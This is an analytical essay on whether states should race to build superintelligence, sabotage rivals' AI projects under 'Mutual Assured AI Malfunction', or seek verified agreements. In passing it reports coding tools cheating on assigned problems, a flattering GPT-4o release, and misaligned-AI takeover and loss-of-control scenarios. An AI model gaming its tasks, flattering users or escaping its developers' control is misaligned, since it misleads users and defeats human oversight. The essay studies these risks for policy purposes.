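# Whether a state facing powerful AI should build it, block rivals, or take another course

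## The choice and the argument that leaves only two options

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, and nobody has built it. A government that expects a rival to have it soon must decide whether to develop it first, stop the rival, or do something else. The decision is most pressing for the United States and China, whose companies make the most capable AI systems, but what they decide will affect every other state. Many people in the public debate treat developing it first and stopping the rival as the only serious options. That view depends on a few linked premises, and it is easy to accept the conclusion without noticing all of them.

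### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches people across most tasks, a weaker notion than superintelligence. Its exact definition varies among writers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reserve the term for systems that do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, requires only that a system be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Whether AGI has arrived depends a good deal on which definition one uses.

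The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters more to a state's strategy than the exact threshold for either. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or not it had the technology first. Superintelligence is the clearest case in which the benefit might come from being first.

That prize is a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on other great powers, even nuclear-armed ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A cyberweapon that wrecked a rival's power grid could give its owner subnuclear dominance, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage in the full sense, because it would remove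 that option too, for instance by revealing where submarines hide and mobile launchers move, or by shooting down whatever the rival launched.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot correct. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes to it. Armies and companies might become too dependent on automation to switch it off, one person might deliberately release a dangerous system, or AI that does AI research might improve faster than its safeguards. The third route is the most relevant to a race. If ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human pace, sped up the field even tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year, and human overseers would have very little time to notice a mistake.

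Here, building means that a state develops the most powerful AI itself, or backs domestic companies that do, to have it first. Blocking means trying to slow or stop a rival's AI without the rival's consent, through export controls, sanctions, sabotage or attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a standing threat of this kind, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which great powers deter bids for dominance by threatening to disable the AI projects behind them. A moratorium differs from blocking because it is an agreed halt to the development of superintelligence.

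### Where AI stood in late 2026

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic says the model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Mollick judged it "almost" AGI by his own definition, with gaps in many tasks. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes her study, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that top Epoch's own capabilities index. So systems that some careful users place near AGI still fall short at ordinary office work, and superintelligence remains a forecast.

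American AI companies lead their Chinese rivals. In early December ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put China six to seven months behind, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that the lag may grow to nine. The gap looks smaller when measured by test scores. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) carried a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of 5 October, in which the best Chinese model trailed by only 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of test questions and tasks (81.1 against 83.4). These findings are compatible, since a model half a year old may score only a few points lower on a given test. But a politician can cite a respectable number to show either that China is far behind or that it is about to catch up.

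### Leader, close rival and middle power

The United States currently leads, and it can extend its lead or give up some of it to be more cautious. It can also block rivals without force, by withholding advanced chips. But it has no agreed idea of how large a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down how big it should be. None had a clear answer, and she took their implicit answer to be "the larger, the better". A government that reasons this way will never consider its lead large enough to stop building.

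The margin also depends on what the leader does. Chinese companies gain from following closely, partly through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). ChinaTalk estimates that without such help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) concludes that the leader should ask how large the gap would be if it slowed down, which today's gap does not show.

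China is the close rival. It can build, but it starts later and has much less compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly sixteen to one. China must therefore weigh joining a race it may well lose against interfering with a project it may come to see as a threat to its survival. Katzke and Futerman think it might interfere by attacking data centres or chip plants before the leader's project is complete.

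A middle power has real economic or diplomatic weight but cannot lead in frontier AI or stop the leaders on its own. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states with their own AI companies, data centres and chip plants could carry out a first superintelligence project, which excludes nearly every country. Even if racing is sound advice for the United States, it is of no use to middle powers such as Canada or Indonesia.

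### The four premises

The argument that a state has only two options appears in pieces across this literature. The version below is a reconstruction, and no single author necessarily accepts all of it.

1. Someone will build superintelligence unless others stop them.
2. The first holder will gain a decisive advantage.
3. Other states cannot trust the holder with that advantage.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that, left alone, events will put some state in a position to dictate to the rest. Premise 3 makes that outcome intolerable to every state except the holder. A state must therefore hold superintelligence first or stop others from getting it. Holding it first, however, protects the state only on a further premise:

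4. The builder can control what it builds.

The case for blocking rivals does not depend on premise 4. As Hendrycks and colleagues observe, a rival's powerful AI threatens other states' survival whether or not the rival keeps control of it. Doubts about control therefore weaken the case for building without much affecting the case for blocking.

The reasoning also has a gap, because states can "stop others" by agreement as well as by blocking them. Premise 3 is only about what a rival would do with superintelligence. The three premises leave a choice between building and blocking only if we also assume that the rival would break an agreement. A government might think a rival's intentions thoroughly bad and still accept a treaty if it could check that the rival was complying.

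The United States and China already distrust each other. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* collected statements from September 2026, including President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Senator Ted Cruz's remark that if there must be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. President Xi had warned in June of a loss of control. Yet Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that China's government rejects calls to slow down because it sees them as an American effort to assert technological dominance. Each side can make the four-premise argument with the other as the untrustworthy holder of powerful AI. If both do, each side's effort to protect itself confirms the other's fears.

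### If a premise fails

Premise 1 could be false because superintelligence is out of reach or because nobody is seriously trying to get there first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "replacement doctrine" for the view that AI will take over much human work without bringing radically new powers. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they see little of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. They think China might start racing, though, if it came to believe that a race was on. If they are right, an American rush to build first could create the competitor it was meant to forestall. A state that was racing would have reasons to hide it, so public behaviour is weak evidence. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project of the necessary size would probably be impossible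 to keep secret.

Premise 1 is also weaker if states have self-interested reasons to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a formal model of rivalry between superpowers, finds that a mutual moratorium is possible once the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of supremacy.

Katzke and Futerman explain that premise 2 requires two demanding conditions. Military capability must jump so quickly that others cannot keep up by running their own projects, and the new capability must defeat nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues report doubts about both. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other writers expect spies to shorten any lead. If premise 2 is false, a state that comes second may lose wealth and influence but stays independent, and it becomes hard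 to justify risking a war to avoid that outcome. Dominance below the nuclear level would still be a serious worry. Governments that wrongly believe premise 2 can also do harm, since Rendall and colleagues note that an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

If premise 3 fails, some states can live with another state's lead. A close ally of the leader might reasonably prefer this to its own expensive project. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI may help countries make binding commitments, which would let a state that has it reassure even its enemies. Katzke and Futerman extend the premise to the winning country's own citizens, who might have as much cause for distrust as foreigners do, because whoever controlled a superintelligence would have unprecedented power at home. A state that built first to defend its democracy could therefore lose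 that democracy, even if the state itself was protected.

The failure of premise 4 weakens the argument most. Amadori and colleagues find that two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but differ on control. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the operators of a superintelligence will keep control of it and come to dominate everyone else, while the "extinction doctrine" holds that they will lose control, with humanity's extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result. If the extinction doctrine is right, no one wins, a state has as much reason to fear its own project as its rival's, and both states have a reason for restraint.

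Premises 2 and 4 are in tension, which is probably the argument's most awkward feature for those who want to build. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, and Katzke and Futerman argue that the theoretical risk of losing control is highest under those conditions. Evidence that the advantage would be larger therefore tends also to be evidence that it would be harder to keep. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that a runaway cycle of automated AI research might yield a strategic monopoly but would probably lead to loss of control.

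A government might treat premise 4 as a matter of probability, put the chance of losing control at one in ten, and still go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this, and contrast it with the physicist Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

### What the evidence can settle

No single kind of evidence tests all four premises. Strategic argument is good at exposing positions that undermine themselves. Katzke and Futerman, for example, grant the assumptions behind racing without defending them and ask what else would follow, but their method cannot show whether those assumptions are true. Formal models do similar work more precisely because they identify the quantity a decision depends on, but the modeller has to supply the values. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* itself says that the room for a moratorium currently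 looks limited.

Historical cases are useful because they involve real leaders who were frightened and had something to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Such episodes bear on premise 3 and on how far states will go to block rivals, but they offer very little evidence on premise 4, because a bomb has no aims of its own. Wargames let researchers watch people choose in a scenario that has never occurred, though the players risk nothing if they choose badly. Surveys record what people believe. The 2,778 experts in a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite gave an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved to much earlier dates, and the speed of that change is a reason not to rely heavily on any of them.

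Technical studies are the best guide to whether a state could slow a rival or check that it was keeping an agreement. But they have to work from present systems, and Rendall and colleagues warn that AI capability is harder to count than missiles. What governments have done is a useful check on what they say. American leaders talk of a race, yet the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it has not consistently raced. Analysts still have to infer motives from conduct, and the public record may omit a secret project.

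## The case for building first, and what its own assumptions imply

People who want the United States to build superintelligence first usually accept that it would be dangerous, but they think it would be more dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian rival. They also think a country with a comfortable lead could be more careful. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht disputes this kind of conclusion but says nobody contests the logic. According to this logic, if the best AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, a country must either own such a system or live at the mercy of those who do. Most critics, including Leicht, attack the premises, but Katzke and Futerman accept them and work out more of their implications than supporters of building first do.

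### The argument for a long lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for building first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main illustration is the Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that a lead of one to three years would therefore be as decisive as the coalition's. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, partly because automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

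Aschenbrenner did not expect China to stay behind on its own. In 2024 it could already make AI chips with a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, and over the previous decade it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. It could steal the algorithms it lacked because American companies guarded them so badly, so he wanted those companies secured immediately. He argued that a two-month lead would force the United States to rush, while a two-year lead would leave some time for safety work.

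*Situational Awareness* calls the idea of a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country could gain so much by cheating. Cold War arms control left each side with thousands of warheads, so a cheat who built a few more gained very little. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which one secret crash programme could give the cheat an overwhelming advantage. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal later, once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

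In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and so bring about an "eternal 1991", an allusion to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Tegmark, who considers this strategy contrary to American security interests, writes in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that Amodei and the research organisation RAND call it the "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make a more recent case for democracies acting together, centred on data centres. They think the democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead.

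In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, turned the idea into a policy proposal, recommending that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. AGI is a weaker technology than superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States can keep the general technological advantage over China that most of its politicians want without racing to superintelligence.

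Some of the people making this argument also profit from it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mentions that OpenAI has opposed some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt the United States in a race with China. The argument could still be right, but governments should not count each company that repeats it as independent support.

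ChinaTalk estimates that China would be well under two years behind even without help from American models. If so, very good security alone would not produce the long lead that Aschenbrenner wanted. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds the essay's forecasts for specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to respond as it would to a security emergency, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed.

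### Speed with openness

Aschenbrenner wants speed and secrecy. The political scientist Sarah Kreps also defends speed, but wants governments to be able to see what their rivals are doing. Her paper appears in RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when no government knows how far its rivals have got. Progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters, and a government that cannot see it will assume the worst. She argues that similar uncertainty between 1945 and 1962 led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

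States would have less time to miscalculate if they passed through this period faster and could observe one another's test results and computing power along the way. Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because a leader could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, for example, and might avoid a crisis that neither side wanted.

This argument supports a different race from the one Aschenbrenner describes. Kreps treats AGI as a forecasting tool that several states might use under shared standards, and she assumes that it is 15 to 30 years away. She admits that a state that opens up may lose ground to one that does not. Clarity would also be less calming if premise 2 were true, because a government that knew its rival was six months from a decisive advantage would know how long it had left to attack. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues,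 argues that whether a war breaks out depends on too many hidden interactions for any computer to predict, and that there is hardly any data for testing such forecasts.

### What a well-informed rival would do

Katzke and Futerman add an assumption that the case for building first also needs, which is that states understand what superintelligence would mean and put their own survival first. A nuclear power that saw its rival close to superintelligence would then expect to lose its deterrent, and therefore its independence, and would have good reason to take large risks to prevent that. An all-out nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal, but a limited cyber or conventional attack on data centres and chip plants might not be. Chinese leaders might count on Washington's own desire to avoid a nuclear war. They could reasonably take "eternal 1991" as a description of what would happen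 to them if they waited.

A rival could also steal the technology and keep pace, which would expose the United States to the dangers of a race without giving it the lead. But if security prevents theft, a rival that is falling behind has only force left as an option. Strict security might also put off talented researchers, and would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

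Katzke and Futerman reject three ways out. Rivals might not have noticed that superintelligence matters, but then the builder has nobody to race. The builder might deceive them about its progress, but a project that used so much electricity and so many chips would be very hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would have to be so close that neither side had time for safety.

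The dilemma is especially awkward for Aschenbrenner because he wants both tight security and a long lead. He would offer China a deal once American victory was clear, but that is also when China would have the most to gain from attacking. And if premise 3 is right, China could not trust the promise of non-interference. *Situational Awareness* warns that the incentives for first strikes would initially be "tremendous". The choice might be less stark than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A rival might steal enough to feel safe without stealing enough to catch up, and American nuclear weapons would make any attack on American soil extremely risky. For these reasons a race might not end in war, but a government would be unwise to depend on them.

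The same assumptions make losing control both more harmful and more likely. An AI system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the state that built it. Because a decisive advantage requires speed, methods of control might also fail before researchers could replace them. A slow, steady lead could in principle become decisive without that rush, but Katzke and Futerman think rivals would foresee this and would attack or copy the project well before then.

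The last danger they raise is a coup at home, which would become much easier for whoever ran the project, whether that was a company, an official or part of the security services. Aschenbrenner writes that a dictator with obedient robot police and soldiers would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. That would be as true of an American ruler as of a Chinese one. He hopes that the American constitutional tradition would hold, but a race would make that harder because the project would have to move quickly and in secret.

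Supporters of building first can reply that China already has fewer checks on power, so an American project is still the better choice. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable if the United States stayed liberal and democratic, but they doubt that it would. The magazine Current Affairs criticizes Amodei's plan more harshly, arguing that it would arm a government that is already an aggressor.

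### A 10 per cent risk against a 20 per cent risk

Holding back has dangers too, so none of this proves that a state should do it. Katzke and Futerman give an example that favours their opponents. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. It also believes that if it does not build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage, and the United States considers these equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would build because 10 per cent is the smaller risk, and its leaders could decide this without being reckless or badly informed.

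The answer can change if extinction is worse than domination by China. If domination counts as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of *x*, and China would run the same 10 per cent risk of losing control, then the expected loss is 0.1*x* from building and 0.2 × (0.1*x* + 0.9), or 0.02*x* + 0.18, from holding back. These are equal when *x* is 2.25, so a government that thought extinction three times as bad as Chinese domination should hold back. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote as an extreme case, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

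The example also leaves out war and the collapse of democracy at home. Suppose *w* is the chance that building leads to one of these even if the AI stays under control. In the original version, where all disasters count equally, the state then comes through safely with probability 0.9 × (1 − *w*) if it builds and 0.8 if it does not. Building stops being the safer choice once *w* passes about 11 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. But a government could accept the racers' view of China and still decide against building because of a fairly modest risk of war.

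Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count more ways for a race to go wrong. They describe five possible catastrophes, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its makers' intentions, takes over
- whoever controls the AI uses it to dominate everyone else
- a state goes to war to stop a rival's project
- rapid change causes one disruption after another until society cannot recover
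- people hand over decisions to AI gradually until they have no real control left

The five risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to answer the others. Even small risks add up, since five independent risks of 3 per cent each make a combined risk of about 14 per cent. Supporters of racing can fairly object that most of these catastrophes could also happen if China built the system. The important quantity is therefore how much racing adds to the total risk, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

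The 20 per cent chance of a Chinese project is probably the most important number in the example, because the United States can influence it. An agreement that reduced it to 5 per cent would make holding back the safer choice, even for a purely self-interested state. Katzke and Futerman therefore see the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

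Racers doubt that agreements could lower the number by much. RAND's model of the race weighs the benefits that states see in moving first against the risks they see, and it suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. This supports the racers' prediction that others will go ahead. But because the model uses perceived benefits and risks, it is better evidence of what governments are likely to do than of what would be good for them.

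### Whether the lead would be decisive

Fearon thinks a state would gain much less from winning the race than the racers suppose. In his paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States could not safely invade it. Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is weak evidence of how much a technological lead would help against China.

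To escape this situation, a state with superintelligence would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. A disarming strike needs thousands of steps to go right the first time, without a realistic test. The defender can make this harder by using decoys, moving its weapons unpredictably and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. A near-perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to deliver their weapons by other means.

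Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would produce weapons nobody can yet imagine. Fearon objects that if one may assume any capability at all, policy discussion becomes pointless. He adds that racing for such powers would not even make sense, because nobody could safely trust their own government with them.

The disagreement is partly about time. Fearon's countermeasures are plausible, but armed forces usually take years to change, and Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be enough. Fearon replies that the attacker would face delays too, since new weapons need factories and soldiers must learn to use them. He admits that AI could make a first strike more tempting for a while, particularly in a crisis, and that states might take dangerous steps to restore their deterrents. On balance, his argument is stronger than the claim that a lead of months would disarm a nuclear power,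 but it is less reassuring about what frightened leaders might do in the meantime. If governments came to agree with him, they would expect to gain less from building first, and the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman describe would shrink.

A lead of months could matter so much only if AI greatly accelerated its own development. Some evidence suggests that this has begun. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90 per cent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so AI's share may now be higher.

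But AI's share of programming doesn't measure how fast research is going. If programming took half of a researcher's time and AI reduced that to nothing, research would only double in speed, because everything else would take as long as before. Hong's tests of leading models on real work also suggest that people still have a lot to do. China's lag, which is still a matter of months, is weak, indirect evidence against an explosion. If the leaders' research were accelerating sharply, they should be pulling away, but Chinese companies learn from the leaders' models and would benefit from some of the acceleration.

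Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also wrote for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. At the end of 2026, that date looks early, though models have improved too quickly to rule it out. Even if he is right, a state would still have to turn such systems into a military advantage that no rival could match.

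### Whether the builder would keep control

Brundage's main concern is that competition leads developers to cut corners. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that the company may relax its safeguards if competitors do. By the companies' published accounts, outside testing in 2025 lasted days or weeks, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. Better procedures account for some of this speed, but Brundage argues that if they accounted for all of it, companies would also be fixing more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and users found that coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, sometimes cheated on the problems they were given.

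These faults were minor, and Brundage's evidence comes from commercial competition, mostly between American companies. A supporter of racing could use it to argue for a single national project, which would at least end the competition at home. But that project would still face pressure from China, and it would bring back the problems that Katzke and Futerman describe, because it would give a rival one target to attack and leave a few people in charge of the result. The larger worry is that the same habits would continue as systems became more capable. Brundage observes that building AI that knows what people want is getting easier, but making sure it cares is harder. Dubach also thinks that research on deceptive behaviour by AI has weakened Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

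Amodei has himself become a prominent source of warnings. In January 2026 he published a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace* on the risks of powerful AI, and Axios reported his concern that governments, companies and the public were underestimating those risks. He remained optimistic that humanity would come through.

The best reply from those who favor racing is that safety research needs advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument fairly before rejecting the case for racing. Researchers cannot be sure that findings from a weak system will hold for a much stronger one, and strong systems could do some of the research themselves. A country that slowed down might therefore slow its safety work by nearly as much and gain very little.

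This is a good reason to study the most capable systems available, but it does not show that a state should try to produce the next ones as fast as it can. Safety researchers also need time and computing power, and developers in a race have reasons to use both to make their systems more capable. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher that would help make later systems safe, and promised the team responsible 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured. It disbanded the team in 2024, reportedly without keeping the promise.

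## The case for blocking rivals

A government that blocks a rival only has to keep it from finishing its AI project, and does not have to win a race or trust its own engineers. More countries can block a rival's project than can build powerful AI themselves. Russia, for example, has little chance of leading in AI but could still damage the projects of countries that do.

### From withheld chips to open attack

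The mildest way to block a rival is to withhold what it needs, as the United States does when it refuses to sell China advanced AI chips. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the supply chains for the best hardware are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. A state can also withhold knowledge by guarding its companies' models against theft and distillation. Neither measure involves violence. Sanctions are harsher because they can hurt parts of the rival's economy that have nothing to do with AI.

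The options beyond sanctions all involve damaging something. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney ranks them by severity, from cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, through assassinations and missile strikes, to nuclear weapons. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the severe options than the mild ones. The biggest step is probably from covert to open attack. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas an open strike on another country's civilian AI industry would be far outside accepted behaviour.

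Mild forms of blocking can make harsh ones more likely. Katzke and Futerman worry that strict security leaves a trailing rival no option but force. The same worry applies to chip controls because, as Delaney notes, China might have the same models and still lack the computing power to compete. A leader should therefore not assume that strict security and chip controls are a safe alternative to a confrontation.

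### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the best-known argument for blocking in 2025, when they proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Suppose Chinese leaders learn that an American company is about to let AI systems do all its research and design their own successors, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". If the Americans keep control of the result, they may soon have weapons that China cannot match. If they lose control, the system threatens China as well as the United States. China is safer in both cases if the project fails, so its leaders have a reason to block it even if they don't know which will happen.

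TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says that the United States might threaten cyberattacks on data centres to stop a Chinese project, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might do the same to stop an American one.

The threat of sabotage is useful only if states can carry it out, and Hendrycks and Khoja think they can. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and too hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security. Fixing these weaknesses would take so much time and effort that a company would fall behind its competitors. A government that understood this would expect sabotage if it made a bid for dominance, and might decide not to make one.

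Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that begins with espionage and covert sabotage, rises through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and ends in wider hostilities. Each step gives the builder a warning and a chance to negotiate. They want states to discuss in advance what would trigger each step, to avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see hostile intent, and to let one another verify what those projects are doing.

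Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the world, because states have both the motive and the means for sabotage. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* offers some theoretical support. It begins with a one-off game between the United States and China in which each side sabotages the other, although both economies would grow most if they cooperated. But a state can have a motive and an opportunity for years without acting on them. Delaney's point about accepted behaviour suggests that only the bottom of the ladder, spying and network intrusion, resembles what states do now.

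### A forecast and a recommendation

People who argue about MAIM often confuse a forecast of what states will do with advice about what they should do. Delaney separates the two. He breaks the forecast into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming for simplicity that the United States leads and China does the blocking:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
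2. If so, China will take forcible action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole forecast. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. A damaging attack would therefore lead to a confrontation in two cases for every three in which MAIM works as intended.

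These are one researcher's estimates, probably not meant to be accurate to within ten points. They may also understate how often MAIM would work, because the second claim counts only attacks that cause a delay. Delaney himself recognises that the threat alone might persuade the United States not to race. The six-month threshold still matters, because ChinaTalk put China six to seven months behind in December 2026. A delay of that length could erase most of the American lead if Chinese companies kept up their pace.

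To judge whether MAIM is desirable, Delaney compares a race that nobody blocks, a peaceful joint slowdown forced by the threat of sabotage, and a nuclear war set off by sabotage. The slowdown would give researchers more time to make superintelligence safe, but the United States would have to share the future with China.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the risk of war. Suppose an American official values a safe future led by the United States at 100, one shared with China at 80, and anything else at zero. She thinks researchers have a 50 per cent chance of making superintelligence safe in a race and an 80 per cent chance after a slowdown. The race is worth 50 to her and the slowdown 64, so she should prefer MAIM only if the chance that it ends in nuclear war is below about 22 per cent. She would accept a higher risk if she thought safety was almost hopeless without a long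 pause, and very little if she thought it was easy.

Her preference would affect ordinary decisions. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity. People who would rather the United States race should want well-protected data centres and a firm promise of severe retaliation. Both groups have reason to fund research on verification.

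### Deterring a project and stopping it

Deterring a rival means persuading it not to try, while preventing its success means making the attempt fail. MAIM's supporters want to deter, but its critics doubt that the threat of prevention would be enough. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state loses its project whether it stops under threat or carries on and is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope.

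This is a strong objection, and a little arithmetic shows when it holds. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the builder, finishing the project costs 5, and sabotage would succeed nine times in ten. On average, carrying on is worth 10 − 5, or 5, while stopping is worth nothing. The builder should carry on even though it will probably fail. The blocker can change this in three ways:

- it can force the builder to spend more than another 5 on protecting the project
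- it can make failure hurt more, by adding a further loss of at least 6
- it can offer something worth more than 5 in return for stopping, such as an equal limit on its own AI

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM could be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence. They say that even a rival determined to race would have to divert resources from research to defence. A threat against the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, could also push a rival towards safer ones without stopping it altogether. And if a rival fortified its project and refused to talk, they argue, other states would at least learn what it intended.

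Threatening to punish a state for building powerful AI is more dangerous than threatening only to stop its project, because a state that expects punishment will prepare to retaliate. The upper part of the escalation ladder includes attacks on targets other than AI, and *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that such attacks turn deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment.

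The third option, offering mutual limits, is probably the most promising. Hendrycks and Khoja say that wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless each could detect and stop the other's violations. They expect the threat of sabotage to push states towards such an agreement. If they are right, MAIM is most useful for enforcing an agreement, and blocking rivals without one may do little to deter a state determined to build.

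### Whether there is a clear line

Critics say MAIM fails because nobody can tell when a project has become dangerous enough to attack. A nuclear strike is a distinct event, but AI improves gradually. Delaney describes how a leading state could add a little computing power at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a line, AI research with no human involvement, and that a line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that vagueness also helps because a rival can safely go right up to a line it can see.

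But the automation of research, unlike a dead power grid, is not an event that everyone would recognise. Axios attributed 90 per cent of Anthropic's programming to AI, which falls short of the line that Hendrycks and Khoja draw, because they distinguish fully autonomous research from research with AI assistance. Yet it is unclear what a foreign government should conclude if the figure rose to 99 per cent, or if people were nominally in charge but approved whatever the systems suggested.

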